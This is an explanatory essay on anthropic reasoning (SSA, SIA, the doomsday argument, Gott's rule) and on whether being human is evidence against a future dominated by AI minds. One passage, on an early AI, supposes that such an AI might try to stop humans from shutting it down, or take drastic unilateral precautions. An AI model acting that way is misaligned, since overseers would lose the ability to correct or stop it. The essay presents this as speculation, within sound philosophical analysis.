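# Does being human count as evidence against a future in which most minds are artificial?

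## The question and the terms needed to state it

Anthropic reasoning means drawing conclusions about the world from the fact that one exists as a particular observer in a particular place and time. (It has no connection with the AI company Anthropic.) Physicists and philosophers have applied it to the strength of gravity, the rarity of intelligent life and the survival of the human species. It also bears on a forecast that a thousand AI minds, meaning artificial systems that have experiences, will exist for every human who ever lives. If the forecast is true, should you be surprised to be human? And if so, is that a reason to trust the forecast less?

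In *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, Pereira (2017) argued that being human is evidence against a future in which most minds are artificial. If superintelligent machines come to make up most of the world's consciousness, a human mind is a surprisingly small and rare kind to have, so he concluded that such machines are less likely to arrive than they otherwise seem. His opponents reply that humans should expect to find themselves human whatever comes after them. The two sides can agree on the technical and economic evidence about AI, and even start from the same forecast, such as one of those that *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) collected from experts. They disagree about what, if anything, a person should infer from being human.

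### Where observers can find themselves

The uncontroversial part of anthropic reasoning concerns selection effects. Suppose you catch a hundred fish in a pond and all of them are longer than six inches. If smaller fish can slip through your net, the catch is no evidence that the pond has none. In *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) borrows this example from the astronomer Arthur Eddington and applies the same reasoning to observers. Every observation requires an observer, so observers find themselves only where observers can live. Bostrom calls the resulting bias an observation selection effect.

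The fact that intelligent life arose on Earth does not by itself show that such life arises on most planets like Earth. However rare intelligent life is, anyone who considers the question comes from a planet where it arose. Bostrom imagines a pollster who telepathically asks every intelligent species in the cosmos whether intelligent life evolved on its planet. They all answer yes, so she learns nothing about how easily such life evolves unless she can count the replies.

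Our existence can sometimes be evidence about the world. For example, it counts against the hypothesis that intelligent life is so improbable that it most likely would have arisen nowhere. The hard cases, which include forecasts about AI minds, are those in which some observers would exist under either hypothesis, and the hypotheses differ only in how many there are and what kind.

The word "anthropic" misleadingly suggests a concern with humans alone. The cosmologist Brandon Carter coined the term "anthropic principle" in 1974 and came to doubt his choice. He explains in *Anthropic principle in cosmology* that he meant the word to cover extraterrestrials with comparable intellects as well.

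### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Stating the dispute exactly takes three terms from probability theory. A prior is one's probability for a hypothesis before considering a piece of evidence, and a posterior is one's probability afterwards. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Bostrom's *The Doomsday Argument*, another chapter of the same book, illustrates these terms well.

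One urn holds ten balls and another a million, and the balls in each carry the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. From the outside the urns look alike. You toss a fair coin to choose one, draw a ball at random and find that it is number 7. Your prior for the ten-ball urn was one half. The likelihood of a 7 is one in ten if you chose the ten-ball urn and one in a million if you chose the other. To get the posterior by Bayes' theorem, multiply each prior by its likelihood, then divide the product for the ten-ball urn by the sum of the two:

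(1/2 × 1/10) ÷ (1/2 × 1/10 + 1/2 × 1/1,000,000) ≈ 99.999%

A 7 is a hundred thousand times more probable from the small urn than from the large one, and this ratio makes the draw evidence for the small urn. If a 7 were equally probable from both urns, drawing it would not favor either, even if 7s were rare in both. The prior also matters. If you had initially given the ten-ball urn a one-in-a-million chance, the same draw would have raised it to only about 9%, and the large urn would still have been the better bet.

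Bostrom adds a stubborn player, Mr. Simpson, who sees the 7 and still gives even odds. To persuade him, one can ask what probability he would have given to a 7 before he looked, had he known that the urn held ten balls. He will presumably say one in ten, and the updated odds then follow by arithmetic. The question works because Simpson had drawn the ball before he knew its number. A person who reasons from being human was never in that position. She has known she is human for about as long as she has known anything, and it is far from obvious what probability she should have given to it beforehand. Much of the disagreement about AI minds is over what this likelihood should be.

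### Observers, reference classes and two assumptions

A self-locating belief is a belief about who, where or when one is, as opposed to what the world contains. In *A Stranger Priority* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith imagines that God has made ten exact copies of you in ten white rooms whose numbers you cannot see. You could know everything about the building and still not know which room is yours. The natural answer is to give each room a probability of 10%. Anthropic reasoning becomes contentious when people use facts about their own location to decide between accounts of what the world contains.

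*Anomalous Observers in the Subjectively Identical Reference Class* (2013) defines an observer as any conscious agent. Some writers prefer a smaller unit, the observer-moment, a brief stretch of one observer's experience. Counting observer-moments gives a long life more weight than a short one, and it treats uncertainty about what time it is in the same way as uncertainty about who one is.

An observer's reference class is the set of observers from which they reason as if they had been picked at random. In *Anomalous Observers*, it consists of all observers similar enough that we could have been any of them. There is no settled test for who is similar enough. Bostrom argues that the class cannot be so wide that it includes rocks or so narrow that it excludes everyone who came before the observer, but this leaves many possible classes.

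There are two competing rules for reasoning with these notions. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers in your reference class who actually exist, past, present and future. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you should treat your own existence as evidence for each hypothesis in proportion to the number of observers that would exist if it were true.

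Carlsmith illustrates the difference with a coin toss. You wake alone in a white room and learn that God tossed a fair coin, then created one person in a white room if it landed heads, or a million people in separate white rooms if it landed tails. Under SSA, your probability for heads stays at one half, because everyone who exists wakes in a white room on either result. Under SIA, tails gets a million times as much weight as heads because it creates a million times as many people, so your probability for heads falls to about one in a million.

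Talking about random picks does not require believing in a lottery that assigns waiting souls to bodies. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, compare this reasoning to the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a prize lies behind one of three doors. A contestant can give each door a one-in-three chance because she has no reason to favour any of them, even if she does not believe the prize was placed at random.

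### From the doomsday argument to AI minds

According to the doomsday argument, one's early place among all humans makes a short human future more likely than it otherwise seems. *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology* reports that Carter conceived the argument in the early 1980s without publishing it, and that the philosopher John Leslie first set it out in print in 1989. Bostrom's example compares two possible totals for the humans who will ever live, 200 billion and 200 trillion, and gives the smaller total a prior probability of 5%. Someone alive today is roughly the 60 billionth human. If she reasons as if she were a random pick from all humans, that birth rank is a thousand times more probable on the smaller total, much as ball number 7 was more probable from the small urn. The probability of the smaller total then rises from 5% to about 98%. Leslie stressed that the argument only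 shifts probabilities, so someone who began extremely confident of a long future could remain fairly confident of one, and that people who take the risk seriously can still act to reduce it.

The AI question has the same structure as the doomsday argument, except that the later minds are artificial. A human reasoning about doomsday differs from later humans only in birth order, but when she reasons about AI minds, her evidence is that she is human rather than artificial.

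Brewer and colleagues give an example that fits this question better than the urns do. Alice is Welsh and has spent her life in a cell. She knows that Wales and the USA exist but not how many people live in either. Their method treats the likelihood of her being Welsh as proportional to the Welsh share of the combined population. If she starts by treating every possible share as equally probable, her probability that Wales has more people rises from one half to three quarters. They extend this reasoning to consciousness and conclude that being a conscious human is weak evidence that humans are a large proportion of all conscious beings. The same method produces a much larger shift when only two shares are possible and they are far apart, such as one half and one in a thousand.

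The difference in kind also gives a human some grounds for leaving AI minds out of the reference class. She can tell at once, it seems, that she is not one, and she may doubt that she could ever have been one. People have tried a similar move against the doomsday argument. Pereira (2020) notes in *An Argument for the Non-Arbitrary Existence Hypothesis using Anthropic Reasoning* that we know which period we live in, which arguably lets us exclude everyone in other periods, though he himself favours a class that includes every form of consciousness. The move seems less convincing for later humans, who may resemble us closely, than for machines. But even without machines, the doomsday argument raises the question of whether to exclude minds unlike ours. Neal (2006) points out in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* that descendants who put computers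 in their brains might no longer belong to the class, and the argument might then not lower the odds that they will colonise the galaxy.

The choice of reference class can greatly change the result, as a case in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (Olum, 2002) shows. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten humans on heads, or ten humans and 990 chimpanzees on tails. You are human, and you reason by SSA. If chimpanzees belong to your reference class, only one observer in a hundred is human on tails, so being human raises the probability of heads to about 99%. If they do not belong to it, perhaps because they cannot understand philosophical arguments, you would be one of the ten humans on either outcome, and the probability of heads stays at one half.

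### Two futures and four positions

A numerical example can set out the dispute over AI minds. It has two possible futures, each with 100 billion humans, counting everyone from the first to the last. The human-only future has no other minds. The AI-majority future also has 100 trillion AI minds, a thousand for each human, so humans are one in 1,001 of all the minds that ever exist. Both futures have the same number of humans, so the example doesn't depend on how long humanity lasts, and the AI minds are the only difference. The prior probability is 90% for the AI-majority future and 10% for the human-only one.

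The round figures are only illustrative. The 90% is your credence given all the ordinary evidence, such as the state of the technology, the cost of running it and the chance of a catastrophe that stops it. It leaves out which observer you are. Carlsmith sets up priors the same way, and applies SSA or SIA only afterwards, to decide what a person should infer from her own location. The remaining fact is that you are one of the 100 billion humans, and there are four positions on how it affects the 90%.

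Pereira, using reasoning similar to SSA, argues that being human is evidence against an AI-majority future because humans would be rare in that future but ordinary in one without AI minds. Those who accept SIA reply that a future with more minds also made your existence more probable, which offsets the improbability of being so early. Others exclude AI minds from the reference class because no human could have been one, and conclude that the number of AI minds has no bearing on what a human should expect. Still others reject the idea that you are a random pick. They hold that an improbable position is not by itself evidence, since the same humans exist in both futures and each was always going to find herself human. This view is close to one that Carter attributes to the physicist Freeman Dyson and calls the "autocentric principle".

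## The case that being human counts against a future full of AI minds

In 1969 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott visited the Berlin Wall, then eight years old, and wondered how long it would last. He knew little about East-West relations, but he had no reason to think he had come at a special moment in the Wall's life, so he gave himself a 50% chance of having arrived during the middle half of it. At the start of that half, a quarter of the Wall's life would be over, leaving three times its current age. At the end, three quarters would be over, leaving a third of its current age. Gott told a friend that the Wall had a 50% chance of lasting between two and two-thirds and 24 more years. It came down twenty years later. He tells the story in *A grim reckoning* (1997), a *New Scientist* article that also applies the reasoning to intelligent machines.

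### Gott's rule

Gott published the general rule in *Nature* in 1993, using 95% in place of 50%. If you observe something at no special moment, there is a 95% chance that you are seeing it in the middle 95% of its life. At least one fortieth of its life has then passed and at least one fortieth remains, so its future is between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. *Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old, so by this rule it has a 95% chance of lasting at least another 5,100 years but less than 7.8 million.

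On the day the *Nature* paper appeared, 44 plays and musicals were running on and off Broadway. By 1997, 36 of them had closed, all within the predicted ranges. This record is less impressive than it sounds, because the top of each range is 1,521 times the bottom. Gott also says the rule does not apply when the observer is present at a special time. A wedding guest, for example, should not use it to forecast how long the marriage will last, because she is there to see it begin.

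Gott thinks people may be wrong to hope that space travel, genetic engineering and computers have put us in a special position because they could let us create new intelligent species, including machines. We should expect to live in a century of many discoveries, since people make discoveries and most people live in populous centuries. But living in the very century of a discovery that guarantees a billion-year future would be very surprising, because nearly all observers would come after it. Gott writes that anyone who believes in such a discovery must ask, "Why am I not an intelligent machine or genetically engineered?"

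The rule gives a definite answer for the AI-majority future if AI minds count as later births in the same series as ours. Bostrom's *The Doomsday Argument* uses births because the population has grown so much that most people so far have lived late in the species' history. With 60 billion births to date, the 95% range for future births is 1.5 billion to 2.3 trillion. The rule gives a series a 1/(1 + Y) chance of continuing for at least Y times its past length. Another 100 trillion minds would be more than 1,600 times the number born so far, so the chance of at least that many is about 0.06%.

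This calculation ignores what we know about AI, and Bostrom thinks this omission is a crucial flaw. He imagines that you belong to a gang that will blow up Stonehenge tonight, with the explosives already in the truck. Stonehenge was nearly 3,900 years old when Gott first saw it, so his rule would give it a 97.5% chance of surviving at least another century, even though you know about the plan to destroy it tonight. We also know a good deal that bears on humanity's future, so we cannot estimate that future from humanity's age alone.

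The physicist Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, explains where the reasoning goes wrong. If people observe many things at random moments in their lifetimes, half of those things will continue for longer than they have already lasted. But this is true of the whole collection, before anyone checks the age of a particular member. Once you learn that the Wall is eight years old, the relevant group is things that have lasted eight years, and how much longer they last depends on what kind of things they are. If you know that a festival always runs for ten days and you arrive after eight, you expect two more days, whatever the rule predicts. Caves concludes that the rule suits only phenomena with no identifiable time scale.

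Gott's figures follow from Bayes' theorem given a particular prior. *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) sets out the assumptions. Let N be the total number of humans who will ever live and r your birth rank. If you are equally likely to have any rank from 1 to N, the likelihood of your rank is 1/N. If the prior for each total is also proportional to 1/N, the posterior is proportional to 1/N² for every total of at least r. The probability that the total reaches some larger number M is then about r/M, which is Gott's rule. Under this prior, a total between 1 trillion and 10 trillion is as likely as one between 10 trillion and 100 trillion. The prior contains no information about nuclear weapons, asteroids or computers, and someone who has such information should use a different one.

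### Leslie's version and the two futures

Leslie keeps the assumption that one's position is probably typical and combines it with a prior that reflects the evidence. In a passage reprinted in *The Doomsday Argument*, he observes that if humans spread through the galaxy, he might be among the first 0.00001% of all humans. If they are about to die out, his position is fairly ordinary, because the population has grown so fast that up to about 30% of all humans so far are alive now. He argues that, without evidence to the contrary, one should prefer the view that makes one's position ordinary. *The Noonday Argument* (2021) describes this version as having a more robust basis than Gott's.

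Applying Leslie's method to the running example requires only two likelihoods. Suppose that every human and every AI mind belongs to your reference class, and that you reason by SSA. In the human-only future everyone is human, so the likelihood of being human is 1. In the AI-majority future 100 billion of the 100.1 trillion minds are human, so the likelihood is 1/1,001. The prior for the AI-majority future was 90%, and its posterior is:

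(0.9 × 1/1,001) ÷ (0.9 × 1/1,001 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.9%

In odds, the same calculation starts at nine to one in favour of the AI-majority future. Being human is 1,001 times as probable in the other future, so you divide the odds by 1,001 and get about 111 to one against.

Using your exact birth rank as evidence, instead of just the fact that you are human, would not change the ratio. The probability of having any particular rank is one in 100 billion in the human-only future and one in 100.1 trillion in the AI-majority future, so the ratio is still 1,001.

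As with the doomsday argument, the evidence changes the probability, but the result also depends on the probability a person starts with. The table shows the results for different starting probabilities.

| Prior for the AI-majority future | Posterior, given that you are human |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 50% |
| 99.99% | 91% |

Someone with a prior of 99.9% on an AI-majority future therefore ends up close to even odds, and someone with a higher prior can still expect that future. But few forecasts about AI deserve that much confidence. By this reasoning, a forecaster who allows even a 1% chance that the technology stalls, that a catastrophe stops it or that governments forbid it should conclude that an AI-majority future is unlikely.

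The number of AI minds matters as much as the prior. With ten AI minds for each human, the 90% prior falls to 45%, and with a million it falls to less than one in 100,000. So the argument is strongest against futures with the most AI minds and has little force against a future with about as many AI minds as human ones.

The argument can also count against a future with few but very long-lived AI minds, if we count observer-moments instead of observers. If we count observers and only 100 billion AI minds ever exist, one for each human, the 90% falls only to 82%. Bostrom (1998), in a mailing-list discussion of Leslie's book *The End of the World*, counts observer-moments to answer a similar suggestion about long-lived humans. If each AI mind lives a thousand times as long as a human, and an hour of its life counts as much as an hour of a human's, one in 1,001 observer-moments is human and the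 90% falls to 0.9%, as before. Another post in that discussion concludes more generally that if biological and "postbio" intelligences share a reference class, finding yourself biological suggests that postbio intelligences do not vastly outnumber biological ones. Pereira also gives larger minds more weight.

Leslie himself (2008), in *Infinitely long afterlives and the doomsday argument*, allows that if the world is not deterministic, reasoning of this kind may be unable to support a strongly pessimistic conclusion. This is presumably because, if nothing yet settles how many people will follow us, there is no complete population from which to regard oneself as a random pick. The number of AI minds depends on decisions that people have not yet made, so the same limit would apply to reasoning about AI minds. Bostrom does not accept this limit. He takes the probabilities in the argument to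 describe a person's uncertainty, and a person can be uncertain about the total even if nothing has fixed it yet.

The calculation also leaves out extraterrestrials. Bostrom shows in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument* that knowing about them could cancel the shift. Suppose you knew that a million civilisations like ours never produce AI minds and that a million others each produce 100 trillion. Both groups would contain the same number of biological minds, so being one would not be evidence about which group yours belongs to, and you would have to rely on the ordinary evidence. Suspecting that aliens exist would not have this effect. If you had no idea how many civilisations produce AI minds in large numbers, being biological would be a reason to think that few do, and so to doubt that ours will.

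### What it means to treat being human as a draw

One objection to the likelihood of 1/1,001 is that no human ever waited to find out what kind of mind she was. Bostrom replies that a sample can still be random when you know something about it. A ball drawn from an urn is still a random draw after you read its number, or even examine its molecules under a microscope. He makes the same point with a Swede who, like Alice in her cell, does not know how her country's population compares with America's. Being Swedish gives her some evidence that Sweden has more people, and knowing about her passport or her genome does not weaken that evidence.

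Brewer and colleagues also do not pretend that a person once forgot who she was. They imagine a professor who writes a program that takes in a user's memories and draws conclusions about the universe. The professor cannot predict which of the universe's observers will run it, so the program has to give each the same probability of being the user. If it treats humans and AI minds alike, it will count the fact that the user is human as data with a likelihood of 1/1,001 in the AI-majority future, even if she has known that fact all her life.

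Even so, this does not force anyone to accept the likelihood. Bostrom concedes that a defender of the doomsday argument would need to describe a situation in which a person has all her present evidence except her birth rank, and that he knows of none that works. His best attempt uses alien species to make her unsure of her rank among all observers, but she would still know her rank among humans. A comparable situation seems easier to describe for AI minds, since one can imagine a mind that has read a full account of both possible futures but has not yet learned whether it is biological. It is less clear that someone who has always known she is human should base her own beliefs on what such a mind should believe.

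*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, which defends SIA, nevertheless argues that every other view must accept that the doomsday argument is sound, along with some even stranger conclusions. If this is right, opponents who reject both SSA and SIA may find the argument harder to escape than they think.

### Bousso on thinking machines

The theoretical physicist Bousso (2015) wrote *It Is Easy To Predict The Future* in answer to a question from the website Edge about machines that think. He says we are probably typical among any collection of intelligent beings, provided that we define the collection by general criteria and don't tailor it to make ourselves look special. A randomly chosen human has a 0.1% chance of being among the first 0.1% of humans. Bousso says our chance of being among the first 0.1% of intelligent objects, "human or artificial", is similarly tiny.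 Humans make up almost exactly 0.1% of all minds in the AI-majority future.

Bousso concludes that two scenarios are extremely unlikely. In one, humans survive for many millions of years, with or without the help of thinking machines. In the other, a completely different type of civilisation, such as thinking machines, replaces humans and lasts much longer or grows much larger. Either would put us among the very first intelligent observers on Earth. He accepts that conclusive evidence of a long future would change the probabilities, but says we have none. He does not give a prior, and without one, typicality cannot establish that these scenarios are extremely unlikely. As the table shows, someone who was 99.9% sure of an AI-majority future could apply his reasoning and still give it even odds.

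Bousso does not take this as a reason to relax about AI. He expects humanity to end within the next million years and says that typicality does not indicate whether AI will be the cause. In *Risking human extinction*, Leslie (1999) lists computers that replace humans entirely among the threats that believers in the doomsday argument should re-estimate. The two positions can seem to conflict because they rest on different reference classes. If only humans count, an early takeover by machines is one way for the human total to stay small, so the argument raises its probability. If machines count as well, the argument lowers the probability of a takeover that leads to trillions of machine minds, but not of one that leaves few minds of any kind.

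Bousso answers the objection that nobody has shown we are randomly chosen by arguing that the same assumption is central to the scientific method. Physical theories usually give probabilities rather than definite outcomes, and some of the outcomes they allow are extremely improbable. The electron in a hydrogen atom, for example, could be found a mile from the proton, though the probability is minute. Yet when physicists find an electron, they do not seriously consider that it might belong to an atom a mile away. When repeated experiments give results that are sufficiently improbable under a hypothesis, they reject the hypothesis. Bousso says they are then betting that they are not highly atypical observers.

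The comparison is strongest for theories in which the universe is very large. In a large enough universe, nearly every possible experimental result will occur in some laboratory, so a physicist cannot reject a theory on the ground that nobody would see her result if the theory were true. To reject it, she needs to assume that she is probably not one of the rare observers misled by chance. Bostrom uses the same kind of case to argue for SSA, which he considers the most plausible way to get testable predictions from theories of many universes.

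But the comparison with physicists does not clearly extend to AI minds. The physicists in all those laboratories are the same kind of observer and differ in what they measured. Each set up an experiment that could have come out otherwise, and she can say what she expected before it ran. A human who compares herself with AI minds is comparing kinds of observer, and no experiment she set up could have made her an AI mind. One can therefore accept typicality for physicists who read instruments, as science seems to require, and still doubt that it applies to what kind of mind one is. Bousso's defence shows that some reasoning of this form is indispensable, which is a good answer to anyone who rejects all of it, but it does not settle how widely the reasoning applies.

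### Three objections and Bostrom's replies

A Cro-Magnon who understood the argument could have used it to predict an early end for his species, and he would have been wrong. Bousso concedes that it would also have misled our ancestors of ten thousand years ago. Bostrom replies in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument* that a method can mislead people in exceptional positions and still give most people the right answer. If every human guesses that she is not among the first tenth of all humans, 90% will be right.

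Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver, two critics of the doomsday argument, consider this sort of track record poor. They imagine a population that dies out after 1,000 people, each of whom predicts that the total will be no more than twice her own birth rank. Of these predictions, 501 are right, which they regard as little better than tossing a coin. Bostrom answers that they have chosen the boldest prediction a believer would accept at even odds, so one should expect a result near 50%. If each person had predicted a total of no more than three times her rank, 667 would have been right, and at thirty times her rank, 967 would have been.

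Brewer and colleagues add that every statistical model allows for misleading data. Someone born in Monaco who knew nothing else about the world's population would overestimate Monaco's share of it, even if she reasoned correctly. They note that in anthropic problems somebody actually has the misleading data, whereas in ordinary statistics such data are usually hypothetical.

That difference matters more for the two futures than for people guessing from their birth ranks. In the AI-majority future, 99.9% of all minds are AI minds, and they know without any argument that the human-only future did not happen. Only the 100 billion humans could use the argument, and it would mislead all of them. A defender can answer that the same is true of the urns. Any ball numbered above ten shows which urn it came from, so only the low numbers call for inference, yet a 7 is still evidence. Whether this answer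 succeeds depends again on whether being human is enough like drawing a ball.

Korb and Oliver also object that a sample of one is "catastrophically" small, so the prior will always dominate the result. They grant that one ball can greatly shift the odds between two urns, but think this happens only because the example artificially leaves out every other possibility. Bostrom shows that a single observation can greatly shift the odds among any number of hypotheses if it is much more probable on some than on others. For example, learning that your birth rank was 200 billion would rule out every smaller total. Similarly, a mind that learned it was artificial could dismiss the human-only future from that observation alone. The ratio between the likelihoods matters more than the sample size, and in the running example that ratio is 1,001.

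Korb and Oliver's remaining objection is that one can dilute the doomsday argument's effect by considering more hypotheses. If every total up to some maximum is equally probable, raising the maximum raises the number of humans one should expect, even after applying the argument. Bostrom replies that this would make any forecast of human survival arbitrary. By the same reasoning, people could have calmed their fears during the Cuban missile crisis just by thinking of larger possible populations. The prior has to come from evidence about actual threats, and believers and sceptics can use the same one. Even with Korb and Oliver's own prior, the doomsday argument reduced the expected number of humans from 994 billion to 562 billion, a fall of more than 43%.

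Still, adding hypotheses does change the result for AI minds. Suppose the human-only future keeps its 10%, and the other 90% is divided equally among futures with ten, a hundred and a thousand AI minds for each human. Being human then raises the probability of the human-only future to about 77%. The future with a thousand AI minds per human falls from 30% to about 0.2%, but the one with ten falls only from 30% to 21%. The overall probability that AI minds outnumber humans at least ten to one is about 23%, far more than the 0.9% in the two-future example. The argument counts just as strongly against the thousand-to-one future, but someone who thought ten to one quite likely has much less reason to change her mind about whether AI minds will be the majority.

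### An early AI in the same position

One of the first AI minds could apply the argument to the AI minds that might follow it. Suppose it knows that it is among the first billion, and it thinks there will be either 1 billion AI minds in total or 100 trillion, with a prior of 90% for the larger number. If it includes humans in its reference class, the smaller future contains 101 billion minds and the larger one 100.1 trillion. The AI's position is then about 991 times as probable in the smaller future, so its probability for the larger future falls from 90% to about 0.9%, much as a human's would. If it counts only AI minds, its position is 100,000 times as probable in the smaller future, and its probability for the larger one falls to less than 0.01%.

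Gott's rule would give such an AI an equally bleak forecast, with an even chance that the number of AI minds never more than doubles. If that number were doubling every year, the growth would have an even chance of ending within a year. An AI that accepted this reasoning and wanted to go on existing might conclude that humans were about to shut it down, and try to stop them. One that cared about humans might take drastic precautions against a disaster for which it had no other evidence. These possibilities are speculative, but they could arise even if the argument is unsound, as long as an AI finds it convincing.

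The first AI might object that it knows it is the first and so cannot treat itself as a random pick. This objection carries little weight under SSA. An AI is certain to be first if only one AI mind ever exists, has a one in five chance if there are five, and is extremely unlikely to be first if there are trillions. Knowing its position lets the AI compare these possibilities, just as knowing the number on the ball lets Simpson compare the urns.

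A human can try to avoid the conclusion by leaving AI minds out of her reference class. An early AI would have more trouble leaving out its successors, since the next generation might differ from it only slightly. It could exclude far more capable systems as too different from itself, but it would then have to say where in a long series of small improvements AIs stopped being its kind of mind.

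## The case that existing at all offsets being early

The calculation that cut the probability of the AI-majority future from 90% to 0.9% used the fact that you are human but not the fact that you exist. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), your existence is also evidence, and it favours the future with more minds. The AI-majority future has 1,001 times as many minds as the human-only one, so SIA multiplies its odds by 1,001. A mind in that future is also 1,001 times less likely to be human, so the two factors cancel and someone who started at 90% ends at 90%.

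You start with odds of nine to one, or 90%, in favour of the AI-majority future. If you first take into account only that you exist, you multiply those odds by 1,001 and get 9,009 to one, or about 99.99%. Then you take into account that you are human. The likelihoods are the same as under SSA, so you divide by 1,001 and return to nine to one. A person who accepts SIA therefore doesn't need to dispute those likelihoods. She thinks the argument against an AI-majority future should have applied them to the 99.99% instead of the 90%.

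Critics of SIA mostly object to the step that produces the 99.99%, since it would make someone almost sure of the crowded future merely because she exists.

### Counting the people in your situation

You can get the same answer faster by multiplying the prior for each future by the number of observers in it who share your situation, meaning everything you know about yourself and your surroundings. Both futures contain 100 billion humans, so the products are 0.9 × 100 billion and 0.1 × 100 billion, and the ratio is again nine to one. AI minds don't share your situation, so the result is the same whether there are ten of them for each human or a million.

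Under SIA, the choice of reference class also matters much less. Mogensen (2019) notes in *Doomsday rings twice* that the cancellation works with any class, as long as you use the same one in both steps. If the class includes AI minds, you multiply by 1,001 and then divide by 1,001. If it doesn't, both futures contain the same number of observers, all human, so neither step changes anything. An early AI that accepted SIA would also avoid the bleak forecast about its successors, because the two futures it compares contain the same number of AI minds in its early position.

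The description of your situation has to include more than your species. Suppose 100 billion humans live before machines replace us, but 10 trillion would live if there were no machines. If being human were all you knew, SIA would favour the future without machines by a hundred to one. But you also know that you live in the early twenty-first century, and the same number of people live then in either future. Counting only those people leaves the 90% unchanged.

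### From Dieks to Olum

In 1992, the philosopher of physics Dennis Dieks answered the doomsday argument by arguing that you might never have existed, and that the more people there ever are, the better your chance of being one of them.

Two years later Kopf, Krtouš and Page (1994), in *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?*, proved that the cancellation is exact for any prior. The three physicists separate two probabilities that are easy to confuse. One, P₀(N), is the probability that human history contains N people in all. The other, P(N), is the probability that you find yourself in a history of N people. If you are equally likely to be any person in any of several equally probable histories, P(N) is proportional to N × P₀(N), because a longer history has more places for you. The doomsday argument then multiplies P(N) by 1/N, the likelihood of your birth rank, which gives:

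P(N | your birth rank) ∝ N × P₀(N) × 1/N = P₀(N)

Your rank rules out totals smaller than itself and otherwise leaves P₀ as it was.

They compare this to choosing a house. Suppose one road has ten houses and another has a thousand. If you toss a coin to choose a road, each road is equally likely. If you instead pick a house at random from all 1,010, it will be on the long road 99% of the time. But if you then learn that your house is the seventh from the north end, the odds return to even, because each road has exactly one seventh house.

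Kopf and colleagues say that the doomsday argument is unnecessary for anyone who starts from P₀, which they consider the more basic probability, but that someone who starts from P(N) still needs it. They do not claim to have refuted it. In the running example, the forecaster's 90% is a P₀ if she bases it on the cost of computing and the risk of a catastrophe, because she has then estimated how likely the AI-majority future is to happen, not how likely she was to find herself in it. By their reasoning, she can leave that estimate unchanged.

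But their reasoning assumes that longer histories are more likely to contain you, which is another way of stating SIA. Leslie had already considered and rejected this assumption. In a passage that Kopf and colleagues quote, he says that holding a lottery ticket can suggest that many were sold, but only because you would have existed with or without a ticket. He objects that none of us began as a disembodied soul whose chance of getting a body rose with the number of bodies to be made.

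A defender of SIA can answer that the doomsday argument is open to the same complaint. In that argument, a human reasons as if she might have been a later human or an AI, which sounds just as much like a soul waiting for a body. If she can treat that as a way of spreading her uncertainty, as Brewer and colleagues do, she can treat SIA the same way. Leslie's objection does point to a real difference, though, since under SSA she spreads her uncertainty only over minds that exist, while SIA also includes minds that may never exist.

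Paul Bartha and Christopher Hitchcock developed Dieks's answer in 1999. In his 2002 paper, the source of the chimpanzee example, Olum defended the general principle that you should reason as if you might have been any possible observer. Bostrom, who rejects the principle, named it the "self-indication assumption".

### Who would be right in two universes

A commenter on the forum LessWrong applies SIA to AI in reply to the post *The Anthropic Principle Tells Us That AGI Will Not Be Conscious*. The commenter describes two universes. In each, 10¹¹ humans live and build an artificial general intelligence that kills them. In universe A, the machines are conscious and multiply to 10⁵⁰ minds. In universe B, they are not conscious, so humans are the only observers. Every observer asks which universe she is in.

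The machines in A are conscious, so they know they are in A. A human who accepts SIA starts by favouring A by 10³⁹ to one. She then learns that she is human, which is 10³⁹ times less probable in A, and ends at even odds. A human who reasons as in the doomsday argument starts at even odds and ends almost certain that she is in B. The commenter finds that certainty wildly overconfident, because half of all the humans are in A and would be wrong.

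Another participant objects that "half" counts only humans. Among all observers, only about one in 10³⁹ would be wrong. But the machines are right because they know what they are, whatever humans believe, so their success doesn't support a method that only humans have reason to use.

The count of humans has a different weakness. If both universes exist, half of all humans live in each, but then SSA also gives even odds, because a random pick from all existing humans is equally likely to come from either. SSA and SIA disagree when only one of the universes exists. All humans are then in A or all are in B, so it is not true that half of them are wrong. One could imagine running history many times and counting the humans who turn out to be right, but if all those runs actually happened, both kinds of universe would exist again. The example makes SIA's answer look natural, but it doesn't show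 that someone who accepts SSA must adopt that answer for a single uncertain future.

### Bostrom's three steps

If you know that both kinds of history exist, the cancellation doesn't require SIA. Bostrom proves this in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument* with a calculation about extraterrestrials. In his example, you know that there are a million small civilisations, each with 200 billion people over its whole history, and a million large ones, each with 200 trillion. Humanity is one of the two million, but you don't know which kind it is.

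Ordinary evidence about wars, dangerous technologies and so on might give a 5% chance that humanity is small. The second piece of evidence is that you are human. Under SSA, you reason as if you were picked at random from everyone in all the civilisations, and such a pick is a thousand times more likely to come from a given large civilisation than from a given small one. You were therefore a thousand times more likely to be human if humanity is large. The third piece of evidence is that you are among the first 200 billion humans, which is certain if humanity is small and has a chance of one in a thousand if it is large.

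| Evidence so far | Odds that humanity is large | Probability that it is small |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evidence | 19 to 1 | 5% |
| You are human | 19,000 to 1 | 0.005% |
| You are among the first 200 billion humans | 19 to 1 | 5% |

Someone who left out the extraterrestrials would skip the middle row and end up 98% sure that humanity is small. Bostrom generalizes from this that anyone reasoning by SSA must take into account every being in their reference class, which he calls the no-outsider requirement.

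The requirement also counters a well-known joking objection to the doomsday argument. Korb and Oliver suggest numbering the minutes of your life from the moment you first learned of the argument. The current minute is an early one, so you should apparently expect to die before you finish reading their article. Bostrom replies that your prior probability of dying in the next half hour is tiny, so even a large increase would not make you expect to die. He also thinks no increase is justified, because the calculation leaves out everyone else's observer-moments. You know roughly how long other people live, and a random observer-moment is more likely to belong to a long life than to a short one. That offsets the evidence from being early in a life, just as being human offset being an early human.

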